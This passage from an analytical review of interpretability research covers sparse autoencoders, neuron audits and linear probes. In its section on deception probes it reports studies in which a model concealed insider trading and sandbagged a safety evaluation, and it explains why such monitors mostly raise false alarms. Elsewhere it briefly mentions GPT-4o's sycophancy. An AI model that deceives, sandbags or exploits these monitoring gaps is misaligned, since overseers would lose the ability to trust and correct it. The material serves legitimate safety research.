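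They note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If that were possible, they say, developers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. Researchers can summarize a model by keeping only its main features, but this discards the rare cases in which no simple rule applies, and those are often the dangerous ones.

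They base the rest of their case on a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear theme, but the theme vanished when researchers tried a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent" and want funders to scale back. They prefer representation engineering, partly because a model often behaves much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that the overall organisation matters more than any component.

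Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he is not a neutral judge between the two approaches. His objection about rare cases also counts against his own method, since a single direction for honesty is a far shorter summary than a circuit diagram and presumably leaves out more exceptions. Lillicrap and Kording's point about gases also weakens the weather comparison, because forecasters can average over molecules that are interchangeable. Few people would demand that an explanation of a whole model fit into a paragraph. Engineers understand large programs one module at a time, although a neural network may not be divided into modules.

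Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers many of the same objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), though he doesn't name Hendrycks and Hiscott. He wrote it for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic were organising. He notes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists persist with harder problems. He answers the charge that interpretability never improves anything with cases going back to 2013, when two researchers used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for another type of language model.

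On safety, however, Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case. He says he still can't point to a success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. He even advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety", which is awkward for an investment thesis that depends on safety.

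The dispute was still open in November 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey with contributors from more than a dozen institutions, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow, which is the opposite of what step 3 requires. They treat "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at specific safety tasks, as separate research programmes. The arguments about compression are a much bigger problem for the ambitious programme than for the pragmatic one.

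### The NeuroAI roadmap and its funders

Mineault and colleagues' roadmap, which first appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2025, examines interpretability as one of eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. The others include building digital copies of sensory systems, simulating brains in detail, training AI on brain recordings, and working out the brain's own reward functions. The roadmap gives no numerical ranking, but it sorts the recommended work by how people should organise it. It recommends a coordinated push over about seven years, in a national laboratory, a non-profit or an ambitious start-up, for five projects: better neural interfaces, large recordings of natural behaviour, virtual animals, a reconstruction of the mouse cortex, and foundation models for neuroscience. It lists better tools for mechanistic interpretability separately, among work that ordinary academic research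 can handle.

This may reflect cost more than value, because interpretability research doesn't need a new generation of brain implants. Still, even the people making the case for NeuroAI did not choose interpretability for a large neuroscience programme. Their verdict is also more reserved than that of *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, which one of them wrote for neuroscientists in The Transmitter. It stresses neuroscientists' decades-long head start in understanding tangled networks, but leaves out the roadmap's suggestion that AI researchers may already have taken much of what was useful.

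The roadmap's proposals for interpretability include trying methods from dynamical systems and connectomics, and building new models that are transparent by design. Andreas Tolias, one of its authors, works at Stanford towards AI that is "inherently interpretable", according to the Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*. Building such AI would not explain Claude or any other model that companies already sell.

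The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic organisation that supports research on the brain and ageing, released the roadmap and employed its lead author. Its founder, James Fickel, made a fortune from the cryptocurrency Ethereum and has committed $200 million to the two fields, according to Live Forever Club's *Crypto millionaire funds cutting-edge brain research and longevity science* (2024). Several of the roadmap's authors build or fund tools for brain research, and the roadmap recommends large investments in such tools. These interests are a reason to treat its enthusiasm for brain recording with some caution, but they make its lukewarm assessment of interpretability more credible.

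Other philanthropists have funded related work on a modest scale. The Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* invited proposals to study AI models with neuroscience tools such as representational similarity analysis, which compares how two systems group the same inputs. Such studies were a small part of the call, which also covered brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces. None of the five past projects the call lists examines an existing language model. The institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across four areas of AI safety.

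The Foresight Institute later announced that it was shifting the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. By 2026, the institute's annual budget for AI projects was about $3 million and most grants were between $10,000 and $100,000, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants. Neurotechnology remained a funding topic, but the institute's *Grants* page now lists it under "AI-first science", where researchers use AI to study the brain.

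## Recording: what single neurons and features respond to

Neuroscientists characterise a cell by its tuning, which is how its firing changes as they vary one property of a stimulus. For a cell in the visual cortex, they might rotate a bar of light in steps of ten degrees and count the spikes at each angle. If the cell fires 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 20 times for a bar tilted by 20 degrees and hardly at all for a horizontal one, it is tuned to vertical bars. The width of the curve of firing rate against angle shows how selective the cell is.

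Text varies in too many ways for researchers to do this with most units in a language model. They usually work backwards from the inputs that activate a unit most:

1. Run the model on a large, varied body of text and save the unit's activation at every token.
2. Collect the excerpts with the highest activations, ideally with a sample of weaker ones.
3. Ask a person or another language model what the excerpts have in common. The answer becomes the unit's label.
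4. Give only the label to a separate judge, who predicts where the unit will fire in new text, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

With image models, researchers can also start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise a unit's activation. This is called feature visualisation.

The fourth step matters because a label can fit the top excerpts and still be wrong, as with the BERT neuron whose theme disappeared on a different set of sentences. A list of top excerpts also leaves out the weaker responses, which a tuning curve includes because it covers the full range of a cell's responses. Much of the current dispute about neurons is over whether those weaker responses matter.

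### Why polysemantic neurons looked like an obstacle

InceptionV1, the image network in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, was easy to interpret near its input but hard near its output. The best-known problem was neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer. Language models seemed no easier to interpret, and in one small model a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

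When a polysemantic neuron fires, an observer can't tell which of its meanings applies. Its connections are ambiguous too. If a neuron with three meanings feeds into one with four, the single weight between them could stand for up to twelve relations. Research on circuits depends on interpreting these weights, so polysemantic neurons threatened the whole approach.

A circuit in InceptionV1 suggested an explanation. One layer had a clear car detector, but the next layer spread its signal across several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was storing the car signal in the spare capacity of its dog neurons, and that later layers could recover it. They called this superposition.

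### Superposition in two dimensions

The hypothesis says that a network can store more features than it has neurons if few of the features are active at once. The smallest useful example has three features, A, B and C, and two neurons. Give each feature a direction of length one, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the feature's contribution to the first neuron, and the second number is its contribution to the second neuron. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds to B and C, so both neurons are polysemantic.

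To find out how strongly a feature is present, a later layer can take the dot product of the two neurons' activations with that feature's direction. For A with itself this gives 1. For any two different features it gives the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. This unwanted −0.5 is interference. If the later layer also applies a threshold that turns negative numbers into zero, the interference disappears whenever only one feature is active:

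| Strengths of A, B and C | Read-outs before the threshold | Read-outs after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly in the first row. In the second it finds the right features at half their strength, in the third it misses the weaker one, and in the last it misses them all. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare. If each is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about three inputs out of 10,000, and a network can tolerate the occasional error. Adding dimensions makes room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

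Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network represents two features with two neurons. The features' directions are at right angles to each other, but neither lines up with a neuron's axis. Each neuron therefore responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere and there are as many neurons as features.

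### From a model of vision to the sparse autoencoder

If a network does store features in superposition, researchers have to recover the directions from the activations. The method they adopted comes from a theory of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They proposed that the cortex describes each patch of an image as a sum of elementary patterns, using as few of them as possible:

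patch ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ is the amount of it in the patch. Their program adjusted the patterns and the amounts to minimise this cost:

cost = ‖patch − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error, summed over the pixels. The second penalizes using patterns. S can be the absolute value, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The program learned small, oriented edges from patches of nature photographs, although nothing in it specified edges. These were much like the edges that physiologists had found cells responding to.

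A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a model's activations. It takes an activation vector x instead of an image patch, and it allows only zero or positive amounts. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best amounts afresh for each patch, but a sparse autoencoder has an encoder that computes them in one pass:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

ReLU is the threshold from the example above, which replaces negative numbers with zero. f lists how active each feature is, x̂ is the reconstruction, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually keep the columns at length one, because otherwise very small amounts in f and very long columns in D could make the penalty meaningless.

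In the two-neuron example, describing feature B by the neurons' own activations gives a penalty of (0.5 + 0.87)λ = 1.37λ. With a dictionary column that points along B, the penalty is λ. Over many inputs with one active feature each, training therefore favours a dictionary that contains A, B and C.

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers collect up to billions of activations from one place in a model. They run these through the encoder and decoder in batches and use gradient descent to adjust W, b, D and c until the loss stops falling. The dictionary normally has many more columns than x has entries. Researchers then label each feature from its top excerpts, as they would a neuron.

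Sparse coding is a better example of neuroscience contributing to interpretability than most of the methods investors might mention, because its mathematics carries over almost unchanged. But Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with real cells, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. The sparsity penalty favors descriptions that use few features, whether or not the model computes with those features.

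### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024, and what followed

Anthropic published its first widely read dictionaries in October 2023, from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The dictionary it studied most closely had 4,096 features, including features for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In May 2024 the company applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some of these features responded to the same subject in several languages and in images.

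Researchers soon found serious weaknesses in autoencoders. An autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations loses some information, and the model performs worse when it runs on the reconstruction instead of the original activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Later studies found that simple probes often did as well on practical tasks, and that autoencoders produced plausible features even from untrained networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems.

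Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, but for a narrower purpose. Its researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and look for the features that were active, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two practical problems. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or particular words.

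Their experimental remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model had to name the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features.

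### Cammarata's case that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as informal and as a "working hypothesis". He argues that the networks researchers tried to untangle with sparse autoencoders were never tangled.

He starts with InceptionV1. Gao Yunyi's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!", 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes how his team re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. The training images included many cats and dogs, so feature visualisation tended to add whiskers and fur to its images. The team constrained it to follow the activations that real images cause, and also looked at what pushed the neuron's activation below zero. The team found that the neuron responded to V shapes, including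 a fox's pointed face, flames and the jets of a fireboat. Round shapes such as balls and wheels had the opposite effect.

On this account, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to store the car feature. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

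He attributes the unreadable last layer to InceptionV1's architecture and to weak tools. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture and kept the model size and training data the same, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car.

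Gao reports a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons came to respond to broader features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the ten should instead have each responded to a mix of unrelated things.

This result counts against superposition, but it is less decisive than it looks because the hypothesis predicts packing only for features that rarely occur together, and most photographs contain many curves and circles. A language model must handle huge numbers of rare things, such as individual people and places, which are much better candidates for packing.

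The figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole".

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

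In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools explain some of the difference from the new audits, but the figures also measure different things. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and scored how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations. The new audits count each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative can count as two successes.

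Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the layer, on what the auditor counts as one thing (such as whether similar idioms in two languages qualify), and above all on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he considers only strong activations, in fairly small samples, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He advises against relying on any single score and says he included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

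He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its responses were unrelated.

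The problem with this explanation is that almost any two things can be connected in enough steps. In another of Gao's examples, a neuron spreads from yellow rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Watching a neuron's responses widen during training is better evidence than inventing a story afterwards, but it doesn't show which chains are too loose to count as one job. A fair test would mix in artificial neurons made from random combinations and measure how often the auditors found a single job for those too.

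### Who gains from the claim

Cammarata works for Goodfire, Eric Ho's company, which sells interpretability tools. Customers are more likely to pay for them if they believe that models can be understood. But Cammarata's argument undercuts Goodfire's earlier work. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* called sparse autoencoders the most successful tools of their kind so far, and Sequoia Capital, in an interview with Ho, credited his team with disentangling superposition.

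Some of the praise also came from interested parties. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

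### The critics and the later measurements

MIT Technology Review collected the main objections, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts, who had defended interpretability against its sceptics a year earlier, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that anyone's understanding covers less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and that the essay misleads the public about the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said that the good news has limits and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

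Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could know the job of every employee in a large company without knowing how the company reached a particular decision. The unexplained remainder is also too large for a developer looking for a hidden goal to ignore. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% comes to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

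Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it is now, because in November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, co-written by Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these blocks to zero raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) by only 2.9%. They also traced what each neuron does in different circuits and found that most have one dominant role, though some "are genuinely polysemantic".

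They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them. A judge that saw only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which even a roughly correct description can easily rule out. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activations token by token where it was most active. Replacing the real activations with those predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

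Researchers outside Goodfire reached a similar conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is stronger support than another Goodfire paper would be, because Anthropic had done more than anyone to popularise sparse autoencoders.

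It is less clear how well these results hold up on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes trying the methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. As a simple baseline, it suggests checking whether a researcher learns more from the explanation than from reading the prompt. Safety work is mostly about unusual inputs, so a description that holds only on ordinary web pages would be of limited use.

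### Whether larger models are more legible

Beyond InceptionV1 and Qwen, Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. According to Gao, he also says that better models are easier to interpret. If so, this would greatly strengthen the third step of the investors' argument, that models can become more understandable as they become more powerful.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested one version of this idea on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The researchers allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss as Tigges and colleagues had found, and measured how many neurons it had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about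 twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, meaning ones without separate experts:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
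| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 neuron labels behind a single token at one label per second. AI agents can read much faster, but someone still has to turn that many labels into an explanation.

Larger models start with a lower loss, so a rise of 2.9% allows them a smaller absolute error, which may account for part of the increase. The test also doesn't measure whether individual neurons have clear meanings. The evidence so far is consistent with each neuron becoming easier to label as a model grows, even as each prediction becomes harder to explain.

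inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's choice of what to count made its model look sparser. The figure of 92.2% leaves out a shared block that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. When the researchers ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12%.

### What a neuron responds to and what the model uses

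Recording shows which inputs coincide with a unit's activity. Those inputs can suggest a label for what the unit represents, and the label gains support if it predicts the unit's activity in new text. Recording does not show whether the rest of the model uses the signal, or for what purpose.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both when the prompt is about a password-cracking program and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). Like every neuron in an MLP layer, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description based on them did not mention "John".

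The interpretation of the car circuit went wrong for the same reason. Cammarata and Olah saw a car signal reach neurons that also responded to dogs, and assumed that later neurons would separate the two again. The responses were real, but they didn't show what later neurons did with the signal. Gao reports that Cammarata's team checked the assumption by tracing the signal forward and cutting connections to see what changed.

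## Decoding: reading information from patterns of activity

Researchers decode by choosing a piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true, and looking for it in the joint activity of many units. When they record from a neuron, they instead start with the unit and look for what excites it.

Multi-voxel pattern analysis and linear probes both decode information from patterns of activity by training a classifier on some of the data and testing it on the rest. Brain researchers took up the approach because a single fMRI voxel rarely distinguishes between similar stimuli, such as vertical and horizontal stripes, but the pattern across many voxels may.

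Decoding works similarly in brains and AI models, but the data differ. A brain decoder may fail only because the scans are noisy. A model's activations can be recorded exactly, so if a well-trained linear probe fails, the information is either missing or stored in a form the probe can't read.

### The arithmetic of a linear probe

A probe for truth turns an activation vector x into an estimated probability p that the statement is true:

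p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w has one weight for each entry of x, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer).

Suppose a model has only two neurons and training arrives at w = (−2, 2) and b = 0:

| Statement | Activations | w · x + b | Probability of "true" |
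|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| True | (2, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| True | (3, 4) | 2 | 0.88 |
| False | (2, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| False | (3, 2) | −2 | 0.12 |
| False | (4, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |

Before training, with every weight at zero, the probe gives 0.5 for every statement and the loss is 0.69. With these weights, the loss is 0.13. Larger weights would reduce it further, so researchers usually add a penalty to keep the weights small. Neither neuron would be enough alone, because each takes the values 2 and 3 for both true and false statements, but the difference between the two neurons' values separates true from false. The same calculation with voxels instead of neurons and stripes instead of statements would be multi-voxel pattern analysis.

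### Information that the model may not use

Now suppose the model's next layer computes only the sum of the two neurons. The sum is 3 for both the true statement (1, 2) and the false statement (2, 1), so nothing the model then does depends on whether the statement is true, even though the probe separates true from false perfectly.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that what they call the "decoder's dictum" is false. The dictum holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A classifier can use all the voxels at once, but the brain may have no part that receives the same pattern or processes it in the same way.

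A decoder can also pick up something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's in which the ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A plain probe trained on it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a third possibility, that the probe learns the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Their test works as follows:

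1. Train a probe on a real task, such as labelling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, and keep it fixed wherever the word occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random labels. It can do well only by memorising which word has which label.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. Hewitt and Liang call the result selectivity.

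They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe and a small neural network both labelled about 97% of words correctly on the real task, but the neural network did almost as well on the random labels, while the linear probe did much worse. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on the real task than those on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective, meaning that their accuracy dropped more on the random labels.

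Brain researchers use a simpler version, shuffling the labels of the scans to measure how well a classifier does by chance. Neither check shows whether the system uses the information. The two-neuron probe could pass both, and only changing the activations would show that the model doesn't use the difference.

A developer who only wants an alarm may not care whether the rest of the model uses the signal, as long as the alarm goes off in the right cases. But an accidental association can disappear when the inputs change, and a safety monitor mostly has to handle inputs that nobody collected in advance.

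### Probes for deception, and the trouble with rare events

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested how well deception probes work in new situations. They studied Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

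The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set so that the probes flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this too weak to be a robust defence.

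A calculation shows why such good numbers can disappoint. Suppose a company monitors a million conversations and the model is deceptive in one out of 10,000. A probe that catches 95% of the deceptive conversations, with 1% false alarms, would produce:

- true alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- false alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are right: 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

Reviewers would have to read about 106 flagged conversations to find each deceptive one. Catching all 100 deceptive conversations would raise the share of correct alarms only to 0.99%, because nearly all the errors are false alarms on honest conversations. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

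The probe could still be useful as a first filter. It would cut a million conversations to about 10,000, in which deception would be 94 times as common. A slower, more accurate method could then check those, but such a method may not exist for deception.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Google DeepMind built for an easier problem, detecting when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Because such requests are rare, the researchers set the threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

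Long prompts caused the most trouble. A basic probe averages its score over every token, so a 100-token request for malware inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code accounts for about one in 9,000 of the tokens averaged. The probe the team chose averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

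| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks disguised by an AI | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the prompt | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
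| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than any probe, although the researchers write at one point that their best probe outperforms all the language models. A probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than running a second model, because it uses activations the first model already produces when it reads a prompt. The team also combined the two methods, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing the remaining 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, but the error bars are wide.

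Google has since put such probes into live versions of Gemini. They are a good example of an internal signal that meets Tom's commercial test, because it is reliable enough to change a decision. But the probes classify what a user typed, which a person or another model could read directly. They save money on monitoring but reveal nothing about Gemini's own aims, and they do little against a determined attacker who keeps adapting.

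### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If sparse autoencoders recover the features a model actually uses, a probe built on those features should learn from fewer examples and be less affected by bad data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B. They ran the activations through an autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers, and trained a probe on those.

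Some method usually wins on some dataset by luck, so the researchers tested whether having autoencoder probes as an extra option would improve results overall. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of good examples, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. The extra option didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, plain probes also performed better when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. In one task, the best autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French.

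Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that autoencoder probes did slightly better than plain ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result. The autoencoder probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they used every token of a text and the plain probes used only the last. It fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use every token.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Plain probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of data, and autoencoder probes were clearly worse. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and Kantamneni's, so the two are not fully independent.

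The most convincing reply is that detecting known concepts was never the best use for an autoencoder. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda agrees that autoencoders do worse than simple methods at that task, but calls them "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations. This fits a result from Kantamneni and colleagues, in which a feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, their vote differed from the label for 25% of them. On such sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a plain probe. But the researchers found that a plain probe could also have led them to the mislabelled sentences.

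They also acknowledge that their tasks are only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only a little. Another group found that heavily tuned autoencoder probes did better than plain probes, but the plain probes used a single token.

### Asking questions about activations

A probe needs labelled examples and gives a number for only one question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about activations in plain English. Each trained model, called an oracle, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Software adds each vector to the oracle's residual stream at the matching placeholder.

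The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone they told it to adopt.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets.
- Predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply examples of this kind, without human labels.

An oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, revealing nothing beyond the text. To test for this, the researchers trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name the person's favourite food or sport from the activations, because the prompt didn't include it. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, against 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5.

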